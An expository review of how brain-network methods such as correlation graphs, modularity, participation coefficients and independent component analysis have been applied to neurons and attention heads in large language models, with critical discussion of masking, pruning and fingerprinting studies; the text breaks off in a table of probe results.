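# Functional connectivity analysis of neurons and attention heads in large language models

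## Functional connectivity in the brain and the units of a language model

Functional connectivity analysis is a set of methods for finding which parts of a complex system are active together. Neuroscientists developed it for brain scans. They record many regions of the brain at once, identify those whose activity rises and falls together, and study the result as a network. Since 2024, several research teams have applied the same methods to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, using the model's internal units in place of brain regions.

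Some of these teams draw strong conclusions. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, matched groups of units in four models to known brain networks and called the models' organization brain-like. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, found groups of units that recur across different texts, and suggested that language models may share organizational principles with biological brains. Whether such results also show integration depends a good deal on what the researchers counted as a unit and how they computed the connections. Integration means that a system combines information from different parts into something that affects the whole.

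### From a brain scan to a graph

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through blood oxygen. When nerve cells in part of the brain become more active, their metabolism changes the oxygen level of the blood nearby, which the scanner detects as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. This signal lags behind the neural activity by several seconds. Each image contains one value for every voxel, a cube of tissue a few millimetres wide that holds a very large number of nerve cells. Researchers often average the voxels in a region to get one time series per region.

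The usual measure of whether two regions act together is the Pearson correlation between their series. If $x_i(t)$ is the activity of region $i$ at time $t$ and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the recording, then the correlation of regions $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (x_i(t)-\bar{x}_i)(x_j(t)-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_i(t)-\bar{x}_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (x_j(t)-\bar{x}_j)^2}}$$

The numerator is large when the two regions' signals are above their averages at the same moments and below them together. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1, so a stronger signal does not by itself produce a higher correlation.

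Computing this for every pair of regions gives a correlation matrix. The matrix becomes a graph when each region is treated as a node and each sufficiently strong correlation as an edge. *Disrupted Brain Network Measures in Parkinson’s Disease Patients with Severe Hyposmia*, for instance, correlated 160 brain regions, which makes 12,720 pairs. It kept the same share of the strongest connections for every participant, trying shares from 10% to 50%, and then ignored their strengths, so that an edge was either present or absent. The choice of cut-off affects some of the measures described below.

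### Functional, structural and effective connectivity

Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, define functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neural systems, however that dependence arose. Two regions may correlate because one drives the other, or because both respond to the same sound. Unlike correlation, Granger causality has a direction. X "Granger-causes" Y if the pasts of X and Y together predict Y's future better than Y's past alone. Friston and colleagues still class this as functional connectivity because it describes dependence among the measured signals.

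Effective connectivity is the influence that one system exerts on another. Researchers need an explicit model of the causes to estimate it from a recording. The most popular approach for brain data is dynamic causal modelling, in which they write down several candidate circuits, fit each to the data and compare how well the circuits explain it. The candidates can include regions that nobody recorded, as in a case that Friston and colleagues describe. A Granger analysis had found that coupling between two parts of the cingulate cortex rose when people lost consciousness under anaesthetic. Boly and colleagues later used dynamic causal modelling and found that a circuit with a hidden source in the thalamus explained the data better than circuits built only from the recorded cortical areas.

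Structural connectivity is the brain's physical wiring. Researchers estimate it in living people with diffusion imaging, which tracks how water moves along bundles of nerve fibres. According to the review *Cerebellar Contributions to Cerebral Connectivity in Severe Mental Illness*, the standard version of the method cannot separate fibres that cross inside one voxel, and reconstructions of long pathways include false connections and miss real ones.

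A language model is much easier to work with in this respect, because anyone with its weights can see exactly how its units are connected and can test causes by experiment.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the Llama models that Sun and colleagues studied, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

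Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: at the current token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings in information from those with high weights. (BERT, an older model that Sun and colleagues also used, attends to later tokens as well.) The multilayer perceptron (MLP), or feed-forward block, then works on each token separately. Liu and colleagues write it as

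$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants that the model learned in training. $W_1$ expands the vector, often to four times its length. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately, for example by pushing negative entries close to zero. $W_2$ shrinks the result to the original length so the layer can add it to the residual stream. The hidden neurons are the entries of the expanded vector after $\sigma$.

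### Tokens in the place of time

A transformer has no time axis like that of a brain scan, so most studies use position in the text instead. If a model reads a passage of 500 tokens, each unit produces 500 values, which can be put into the Pearson formula as if they came from 500 brain images. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this with passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens. Liu and colleagues treated the units' outputs as the counterpart of fMRI signals, reasoning that both vary over time in response to input. *FNF* (2026) uses the same analogy to tell whether two models belong to the same family. Sun and colleagues compared models with people who had listened to a story in a scanner, so they had to align the tokens with the brain images. They averaged each unit's values over the tokens that fell within the time of each fMRI image, then applied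 a standard curve for the delayed response of blood flow.

Token position is an imperfect substitute for time. In a brain, the state of a region at one moment helps cause its state at the next. When a transformer processes a text, a unit's value at one token can affect later tokens only in higher layers, through the attention heads, so it never affects the same unit at the next token. The series is a record of the unit's responses to successive tokens.

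Two of the studies do not use a time series. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the size of each unit's activity over all the tokens of a text, so each text gives one observation. Two units can then be grouped in the same module because they respond to the same texts, even if they are never active on the same token. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses only the final token of each of ten million prompts, and links two units when both are important to the prediction on the same prompts more often than expected by chance.

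### What counts as a neuron

All five teams call their units neurons, and they mean different things by it.

| Study | What "neuron" refers to | Kind of unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Output of the second feed-forward layer | Residual coordinate | 9,216 in BERT; 131,072 in each Llama model |
| Liu and colleagues | Output of the whole MLP block | Residual coordinate | One per entry of the residual stream, in every layer |
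| Zheng and colleagues | Entry of a layer's hidden state | Residual coordinate | 768 per layer in Pythia-160M; 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B |
| Yu and colleagues | Unit inside the feed-forward block | Hidden neuron | All layers of three Qwen2.5 models |
| Shilov and colleagues | MLP unit after the nonlinearity | Hidden neuron | 14,336 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B |

A residual coordinate is one entry of the residual stream, or of what a layer adds to it. Whether a unit is a hidden neuron or a residual coordinate affects what a correlation can mean. The nonlinearity acts on hidden neurons one at a time, so the architecture singles each of them out. It does not single out residual coordinates, because the layers read the residual stream through matrices that mix all the coordinates. Apart from some details of how the layers normalize their input, one could rotate the coordinate system, adjust the matrices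 to match, and get a model with the same outputs but quite different correlations between its coordinates. Training may still give individual coordinates special roles, but showing this requires separate evidence.

### Testing influence by ablation

Researchers can study effective connectivity in a model through interventions such as ablation, in which they remove or replace a unit's activity, run the model again and see how the output changes. The simplest version, zero-ablation, sets the activity to zero.

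A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(w)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $w$, and $q(w)$ is the probability after the ablation, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the ablated model gives less probability to tokens that the intact model favoured. If an ablation shifts a model's prediction from an even split between two words to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. Shilov and colleagues found a larger effect when they zero-ablated six hidden neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The median divergence on prompts ending in "an" was 4.99, whereas ablating six randomly chosen neurons left most predictions almost unchanged.

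### Degree, modularity and participation

Once there is a graph, the simplest fact about a node is how many edges it has. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 if they do not; in a weighted graph it is the strength of the edge. The degree of node $i$ is

$$k_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$$

and a hub is a node with an unusually high degree.

Communities take more thought. It would be natural to look for groups with few edges between them, but the best division by that standard is to put every node into one group. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, avoids the problem by asking for fewer edges between groups than one would expect by chance. If the graph has $m$ edges, and one places them at random while respecting the nodes' degrees, the expected number between $i$ and $j$ is $E_{ij} = k_i k_j / 2m$. The modularity $Q$ of a division adds up the difference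 between actual and expected edges over all pairs of nodes in the same community:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{s}\,\sum_{i \in s}\,\sum_{j \in s}\,(A_{ij} - E_{ij})$$

where the first sum runs over the communities $s$, and the other two run over the nodes in each community. Guimerà and Amaral, in *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*, use an equivalent form that is easier to compute by hand:

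$$Q = \sum_s \left(\frac{l_s}{m} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2m}\right)^2\right)$$

with $l_s$ the number of edges inside community $s$ and $d_s$ the sum of its nodes' degrees. They also define the participation coefficient, which measures how evenly a node spreads its edges over the communities:

$$P_i = 1 - \sum_s \left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where $k_{is}$ is the number of edges from node $i$ to nodes in community $s$.

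A graph of six nodes shows how modularity and the participation coefficient work. A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and a single edge joins C to D. The graph has 7 edges. C and D have degree 3, and the other nodes have degree 2. If each triangle is a community, it has 3 internal edges and its degrees add up to 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, to the modularity Q. The two triangles together give Q = 0.357. Putting all six nodes into one community gives 0, and moving C to the other triangle's community gives 0.122, so the visually obvious division has the highest modularity of the three. C has two of its three edges in its own triangle and one to the other, so its participation coefficient is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 4/9, and D has the same value. The remaining nodes score 0 because all their edges are within their own triangle.

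A value of 4/9 is close to the maximum of 1/2 for a graph with two communities. With ten communities the maximum is 0.9, so values from graphs with different numbers of communities are hard to compare. Pedersen, Omidvarnia and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the influence of intramodular connectivity in participation coefficient*, add that the score also depends on the size and connectedness of the node's own community. A node with high participation is not necessarily a hub. Guimerà and Amaral use that word only for nodes whose number of edges within their own community is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the community's average. They call hubs with participation up to 0.30 "provincial hubs" and those with participation between 0.30 and 0.75 "connector hubs". C links the communities but is not a hub in this sense, because it has no more edges inside its triangle than A or B has.

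### Small-world graphs

Two further measures describe the graph as a whole. The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of pairs of its neighbours that have an edge between them. It is 1 for A and 1/3 for C, and the average over the six nodes is 0.78. The path length between two nodes is the smallest number of edges one has to cross to get from one to the other, on average 1.8 in the example. In a small-world graph, clustering is high and paths are short. Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network ‘Small-World-Ness’*, turned this into a ratio:

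$$S = \frac{C / C_{\mathrm{rand}}}{L / L_{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

$C$ and $L$ are the graph's clustering and mean path length. $C_{\mathrm{rand}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{rand}}$ are the same measures for a null model of random graphs with the same number of nodes and edges. A graph counts as small-world if $S$ is greater than 1.

That criterion is easy to meet. All 27 real networks for which Humphries and Gurney could compute their main version of $S$ met it, from food webs to collaborations between film actors. $S$ also grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes. Their fitted curve gives about 1.7 for a graph of 90 nodes and about 160 for one of 10,000, so a high value for a graph of many thousands of model units would be unremarkable. $S$ also depends on density. When most pairs of nodes share an edge, every graph has short paths and high clustering, and $S$ approaches 1. The way of averaging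 the clustering can also determine whether a network meets the criterion. One freshwater food web scored 1.7 under one common definition and 0.74 under another.

### Louvain and Leiden

Finding the division with the highest modularity is computationally intractable for large graphs, so researchers use approximate methods. The best known is the Louvain method, introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) and named after their university. It starts with every node in its own community. It then moves each node in turn into whichever neighbouring community raises $Q$ the most, until no single move raises $Q$. Finally, it merges each community into one node, combining the edge weights, and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

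On the two triangles, the method takes the nodes in alphabetical order. A joins B, and C joins them both. D joins E, but E then leaves D to join F, because F has fewer edges than D and an edge to it is more surprising. D joins E and F on the next round. The method then collapses each triangle into a single node and stops, because merging the two would reduce $Q$ to 0.

Maximizing modularity can hide small communities. Blondel and colleagues tried their method on a ring of 30 tight groups of five nodes, each joined to the next by one edge. The method found the 30 groups in its first pass but merged them into 15 pairs in its second, because the pairs have higher modularity (0.888 against 0.876).

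Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2019), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, showed that Louvain can also leave a community disconnected. This happens when it moves out a node that was the only bridge between two parts of the community. In their tests, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Their Leiden method adds a refinement phase before shrinking the network. This phase may split a community into better-connected parts, and they proved that every community Leiden returns is connected.

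Both methods can also optimize scores other than modularity. In the Constant Potts Model, which Shilov and colleagues used with Leiden, a community's score is its number of edges minus $\gamma$ times its number of possible edges. The researcher sets $\gamma$, the resolution parameter, which acts as a density threshold. The two triangles are joined by one of nine possible edges, so they stay separate when $\gamma$ is between 1/9 and 1. Below 1/9 they merge, and above 1 the triangles themselves break up. The number of communities a study reports therefore depends partly on $\gamma$, and researchers often try several values.

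### Why hubs and communities suggest integration and specialization

Neuroscientists distinguish functional segregation, the division of the brain into specialized systems, from functional integration, the coordination between those systems. Graph measures can quantify both. A group of regions with many connections among themselves can process one kind of information largely on their own, so high clustering and high modularity are treated as signs of specialization. In *Segregation, integration, and balance of large-scale resting brain networks*, a larger modularity $Q$ indicates more segregation. Integration has two common measures. *Toward Developmental Connectomics of the Human Brain* uses short average paths, on the reasoning that information then needs few steps to cross the network. *The Effect of Dopaminergic Therapy in Parkinson’s Disease* uses the participation coefficient and cites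 the prefrontal cortex as a hub that combines sensory, motor and cognitive functions. Murray Shanahan's proposal of a "connective core" in the brain builds on the same idea.

Some biological evidence supports this. In *Neuroscience needs Network Science*, Barabási, Bianconi and colleagues note that brains of different species share a modular layout with interconnected hubs. Long fibres between modules take a lot of resources to build and maintain, and they think these fibres probably aid integration by shortening the time signals take to travel between distant regions. Guimerà and Amaral found something comparable in the metabolism of twelve organisms. Molecules that took part in few reactions but linked several modules were more likely to be present across species than provincial hubs, which have many more links but mostly within one module. This may be because a module has more alternative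 routes within it than to other modules.

In these cases an edge is a nerve fibre or a chemical reaction, which can carry a signal or a substance from one node to another, whereas an edge in a correlation graph shows only that two nodes share a pattern of activity. A region that correlates with several communities might be combining their information, perhaps even producing synergy, which is information available only from several sources together. It might also be responding to something that affects them all. Similarly, a language model unit that responds to every full stop could correlate with units in many communities, and so score high on participation, without taking any information from them.

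## Functional networks found with independent component analysis

Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023), in *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a small language model, Galactica-125M, with an experiment designed for brain scanners. They alternated blocks of prompts on one subject, such as palaeontology, with blocks on unrelated subjects, and recorded 259,744 internal values for every token the model generated. Many of the values that responded to a subject did so again when the team repeated the experiment with new prompts. By comparing a held-out run with the earlier ones, the team could tell which of five subjects the model was writing about. In a control with random prompts, few values responded, and none did so consistently across runs.

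This design tests each value separately against a subject chosen in advance, so it does not show which units act together. Liu and colleagues instead used independent component analysis (ICA), a standard fMRI method that finds networks without a list of tasks. They call the groups of units it finds functional networks.

### How independent component analysis works

ICA treats each recorded signal as a sum of hidden source signals:

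$$x_i(t) = \sum_k a_{ik}\, s_k(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the activity of unit $i$ at token $t$, $s_k(t)$ is the strength of source $k$ at that token, and the loading $a_{ik}$ is the weight of source $k$ in unit $i$. For all units and tokens together, this becomes the matrix equation $X = AS$. Researchers know only $X$ and must estimate both $A$ and $S$. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so ICA also assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others.

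Independence is stricter than a lack of correlation. Suppose two sources switch between 1 and −1 independently, and one unit's activation equals their sum while another's equals their difference. The two units are uncorrelated, so a correlation graph would have no edge between them. They are still dependent, because whenever the sum is 2 or −2, the difference is 0. ICA uses this dependence to recover the sources.

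Liu and colleagues used the FastICA algorithm, which first subtracts each unit's average. It then "whitens" the data, describing them by a smaller set of uncorrelated signals, each with a variance of 1. Finally, it searches for the combinations of these signals whose distributions least resemble a bell curve, because a sum of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves. In the example, each source takes only the values 1 and −1, while their sum takes −2, 0 and 2, with 0 occurring twice as often as either other value. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary combination and adjusts it until it stops changing, while keeping the different combinations uncorrelated.

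Each source has one loading for every unit. Liu and colleagues discarded the units with low loadings, and the remaining units formed that source's functional network.

ICA returns as many networks as the researcher asks for, even if the data contain fewer sources. It also separates the data into networks that are as independent of each other as possible, so its output can be evidence that the networks are specialized, but not that they exchange information.

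A unit's loadings also depend on how much its activity varies. Whitening gives every source a variance of 1, so the squares of a unit's loadings sum to the variance that the sources explain in its activity. A unit whose activity varies widely is therefore likely to pass the threshold even if it has little in common with other units, because one source can consist mostly of that unit. Dividing each unit's values by their standard deviation prevents this. Liu and colleagues do not describe this step in this study, but they added it in their next one.

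### Templates and single texts

The team recorded the MLP outputs of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base while the models read news, encyclopedia entries, mathematics problems and code. They counted 9,216 neurons in GPT-2, one for each of the 768 residual coordinates in each of the 12 layers. A network of 36 neurons could therefore consist of 36 different coordinates, or of the same 3 coordinates in all 12 layers.

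To find recurring networks, they joined the recordings of 100 texts into one matrix and extracted ten networks from it as templates, much as fMRI researchers pool data from several people. They then ran ICA separately on each of another 100 texts and compared the resulting networks with the templates. They measured similarity by dividing the number of units in both networks by the number in either. A value above 0.2 counted as a match because, in their experience, such networks "appear reasonably similar on subjective visual inspection". Two networks of 30 units each must share at least 11 units to pass this threshold.

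With ten networks per text, each kind of text gave 1,000 networks. Adding up the matches over the ten templates gives these totals:

| Model | News | Encyclopedia | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-base | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

The templates recurred often in GPT-2. In Qwen, two or three templates accounted for most of the matches on each kind of text, and others never recurred. ChatGLM had 19 matches in all. The high numbers for GPT-2 show that the criterion is loose. On code, GPT-2 had more matches than networks, so some networks must have matched several templates. One template had 208 matches on encyclopedia entries, so at least one text contained three networks similar to it.

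Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few to capture them, and that extracting more would require longer texts. They do not conclude that larger models have fewer functional networks. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Testing it would require extracting more components from longer texts and counting the matches again. In a later experiment they extracted up to 512 components, but they measured task performance, not recurrence. The three models also differ in architecture and training data, so size may not be the cause.

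There was no null model for the recurrence either. One could be made by shifting each unit's series by a different random number of tokens, which keeps the unit's values but destroys its coordination with other units. If the templates still recurred, coordination would not explain the recurrence. They could well recur, since the units with the largest variance would dominate the decomposition before and after the shift.

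### What happened when the networks were masked

Liu and colleagues then masked the networks, switching off the outputs of their units, and measured performance on several tasks. They had fine-tuned GPT-2 for each task but used prompts for the other two models. The models had to identify the topic of a news article (AG News) or the sentiment of a review (SST-2), judge whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) or whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and answer questions about a passage (SQuAD).

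| Task | GPT-2 intact | GPT-2, random 15% masked | GPT-2, ten networks masked | Qwen intact | Qwen, ten networks masked | ChatGLM intact | ChatGLM, ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 | 0.719 | 0.000 | 0.913 | 0.003 |
| SST-2 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.844 | 0.000 | 0.939 | 0.142 |
| CoLA | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.577 | 0.691 | 0.000 | 0.689 | 0.000 |
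| MRPC | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 | 0.628 | 0.017 | 0.816 | 0.044 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.006 | 0.902 | 0.036 |

In GPT-2, the ten networks contained less than 2% of the units, yet masking them did far more damage than masking a random 15%. The networks differed greatly in importance. Masking a single network of 36 units cut accuracy on AG News to 0.575, almost as low as masking all ten. Masking any one of three others lowered it to 0.66–0.70, while masking any one of the remaining six, including the largest with 72 units, left it at 0.84 or above. Two networks had 15 units each, but accuracy was 0.675 with one masked and 0.848 with the other masked. A few units may be responsible for most of the effect.

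Qwen's results are even more extreme, but they are hard to interpret as the loss of a specialized function. A model that guesses between two answers scores about 50%, so a score of zero on SST-2 means that the model no longer gives either answer in a usable form. ChatGLM's summaries after lesions to single networks suggest the same problem. One lesion made it repeat "12,000,000", and others produced fragments of Chinese and English or nothing. But masking the largest network, with 4,016 units, left a readable summary.

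A double dissociation would be better evidence for specialization. This means that masking one network harms performance on one task but not another, while masking a second network does the reverse. For GPT-2, Liu and colleagues report single-network results only on AG News.

### A few very large units

Massive activations, which are values far larger than the rest, could also explain the breakdown. Language models often contain them. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that a hidden state typically has fewer than ten, and that setting them to zero degrades performance significantly. The damage is often measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In one model in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025),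 perplexity was about 1.8 million when these values were set to zero and 4.98 when they were set to their average.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found a similar fragility in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Liu and colleagues also used. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activity changed, and masked them in order from the largest change until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Masking five units was enough in this model, and it raised perplexity from 11.24 to about 3,340. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, masking three to seven units reduced scores on seven benchmarks to zero. Most of the critical units were in the MLP's second matrix, which produces the outputs that Liu and colleagues decomposed.

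GPT-2 also has coordinates with unusually large variance. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned it on SST-2, then classified reviews using only whether the highest-variance coordinate of the sentence representation was above or below a cut-off. This gave 91.69% accuracy, against 91.77% for the full model. If the networks of Liu and colleagues included such a coordinate, masking those networks could remove most of what the model uses to decide between the two labels.

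Masking random units is a weak control for masking a functional network. *The LLM Language Network* also used this control, and found that removing language-selective units severely impaired language tasks while removing random units did not. But a few outliers can produce the same contrast. In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023), zeroing outlier dimensions degraded performance significantly, and zeroing random dimensions did not. A random selection seldom contains all the units that matter. In Llama-3.2-1B, Qin and colleagues had to mask four units together to raise perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million, and masking any three left it below 25. If a model has five such units, a random 15% of its units will contain all five only about once in 13,000 draws.

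Qin and colleagues deny that their critical units are merely scale outliers. They note that the results were nearly identical at three levels of numerical precision, but this only rules out rounding errors. Their stronger argument is that masking up to 1,000 units with the largest activations did much less damage than masking the few their method found. However, their ranking uses the absolute change in a unit's activity, which favours units with large values. *BERT Busters* (2021) found outlier dimensions in GPT-2 as well as in the older BERT models, but the effect of disabling them varied between models. It is therefore uncertain how much of the damage in Liu and colleagues' experiment came from size alone.

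A size-matched lesion control could settle whether network membership or unit size explains the damage from masking a network. For each network, one would mask the same number of units outside it, chosen from the same layers and with similar average size and variance. If this did equal damage, network membership would not explain the damage. Sometimes no match will exist because the network already contains the largest units. One could then mask its few largest units and its remaining units separately.

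It would also help to replace the units' values with their averages instead of switching the units off. ICA subtracts the averages before it looks for networks, so a unit's constant activity doesn't help define them, but switching a unit off removes that constant activity too. If a model worked well with the averages but failed when the units were switched off, the lesion would have shown the importance of constant activity rather than coordinated activity. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) used a similar design in two Llama models. It set the massive values to zero, set an equal number of medium-sized values to zero, and in a third condition replaced the massive values with their averages. Using the averages caused negligible changes, so the paper concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases.

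The averages would have to be computed separately for each position in the text, because massive activations often occur at fixed positions such as the first token. These activations could also explain some of the recurring networks, since units that all have very large values on the first token would form a network in almost any text.

### Keeping only the networks

In the reverse experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the units in the networks and masked all other MLP outputs, leaving the attention heads unchanged. With ten networks, GPT-2 kept only 86 units on AG News and scored 0.685. With 512 networks, it kept 1,606 units, or 17%, and scored 0.861, the same as the intact model. ChatGLM scored 0.904 on AG News with about 10% of its units and 0.913 when intact. The team concludes that about 10% of the units are enough for acceptable performance.

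Some of the scores do not support this. In the public development set of CoLA, 721 of the 1,043 sentences are acceptable, so a model that always answers "acceptable" scores 0.6913. Qwen gets exactly this score when intact, and both Qwen and ChatGLM get it with 64, 128, 256 or 512 networks. The models were almost certainly giving the same answer every time, so these scores don't measure whether the remaining units can judge grammar. Similarly, 279 of the 408 pairs in the MRPC development set are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores 0.6838, which is GPT-2's score with ten networks.

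The results on AG News and SQuAD are more informative because always giving the same answer could not produce the high scores there. But the experiment does not compare the units selected by ICA with an equal number chosen at random or for their variance, so it shows that a minority of MLP outputs can be enough for a task, but not that ICA is a good way to find them.

### Pruning by functional network

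The same group next used functional networks to make models smaller. In *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) kept the hidden neurons that belonged to a network and deleted others. They changed their earlier method by analysing each layer separately, putting every neuron on the same scale, and looking for networks with independent patterns across neurons (spatial ICA) instead of across tokens.

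Of the several other methods tested, FLAP was the closest competitor. It ranks neurons by how much their activity fluctuates, without grouping them. Both FLAP and the ICA method can add constants to compensate for the deleted neurons. With these constants and 20% pruning, the ICA method had slightly lower perplexity than FLAP in Vicuna-7B (15.85 against 16.27) and LLaMA2-7B-chat (16.69 against 17.09). The intact models had perplexities of 11.32 and 11.60, respectively. At 30% pruning, FLAP had lower perplexity than the ICA method in both Vicuna-7B (21.46 against 24.15) and LLaMA2-7B-chat (23.93 against 25.49).

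The ICA method is competitive, but the small differences give little reason to think that preserving whole networks is what helps. The way the team combined the networks makes this even harder to judge. They divided 3,200 texts into groups of 40 and extracted 128 networks from each group, for a total of 10,240 networks per layer. Each layer has 11,008 hidden neurons, and a neuron could be kept if it belonged to any of these networks. Perplexity also varied with the number of networks per group. In a smaller test on Vicuna, it was 22.3 with 10 networks, 23.2 with 64, 18.5 with 256 and 20.2 with 512. The team suspects that the algorithm failed to converge at 512.

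### Fingerprints of model families

In January 2026 the group used functional networks to detect whether someone has built a model from another developer's weights. The method in *FNF* runs two models on the same ten texts and extracts 64 networks from each. It averages the activity of the units in each network at every token, which gives one series per network. It then calculates the rank correlation between every network in one model and every network in the other, and averages each correlation over the texts. The score is the highest of the resulting 4,096 values.

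| Models compared | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | 0.949 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B, trained further on 700 billion tokens | 0.833 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, trained further on 370 million tokens | 0.596 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and versions with half of the parameters removed | 0.501 to 0.945 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.465 |
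| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | 0.377 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber, trained separately | 0.302 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B, trained separately | 0.206 |

The scores separate most related models from unrelated ones. The team treats correlations above 0.5 as strong, although two Qwen models from the same family score 0.465. *FNF* gives the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B a score of only 0.256, compared with 0.857 from an existing measure of similarity between models' internal representations. Taking the highest of 4,096 correlations raises every score, so it would be useful to know how high the score tends to be for unrelated series with similar fluctuations.

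The reason two networks have similar activity does not matter for a fingerprint. Both models read the same text, and models with shared weights tend to respond to it similarly. A high score therefore does not show that the units within a network combine information.

The low scores are more relevant to the claim that language models have brain-like functional networks. Liu and colleagues based that claim on networks that recur within each model. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they did not use brain recordings. Amber and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture as LLaMA2 but were trained on different data, and even their best-matching networks correlate only weakly with LLaMA2's. The models could still divide processing in a similar way overall. But the networks ICA finds seem to depend heavily on each model's training, which makes them doubtful evidence for an organization common to language models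 and brains.

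## Correlation graphs and hub neurons

Whereas Liu and colleagues reduced a model's activity to a limited number of networks, Zheng and colleagues kept the correlations between all the units in a layer and tested whether these alone could predict how well the model handled a text. They call the pattern of correlations "neural topology" and conclude that it contains far richer information about performance than the units' activity does. They also describe a "default network" and hub neurons, and report that switching off the hubs does unusual damage.

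### Predicting perplexity from a correlation matrix

The team recorded one layer's hidden state at every token of each text. In GPT-2 this gives 768 series, and correlating every pair gives a 768 × 768 matrix. They then trained a probe on the matrices. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property from a larger model's internal values, while the larger model stays unchanged. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the values contain information about the property, though the larger model may not use it.

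The property here was the perplexity of the text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes at position $i$, the perplexity over $t$ predicted tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p_i\right)$$

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, this gives 4.

The team studied models with up to 14 billion parameters, using about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens for each model. They discarded the 1% of texts with the highest perplexity and the 1% with the lowest, then trained the probes on 80% of the remainder and tested them on the other 20%. The probes included a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the matrix by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a graph neural network. The graph neural network starts with a learned list of numbers for each unit and replaces it with a sum of all the units' lists, weighted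 by their correlations with that unit. It then pools the lists over the whole layer and computes a prediction from the result.

The usual score for such predictions is $R^2$, the share of the variation in perplexity between texts that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. The first version of the study, from 2025, gives these results for graph neural networks on a middle layer:

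| Model | Units in the layer | Strongest connections kept | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | All | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | All | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | All | 0.89 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 10% | 0.92 |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 1% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 10% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 10% | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 5% | 0.82 |

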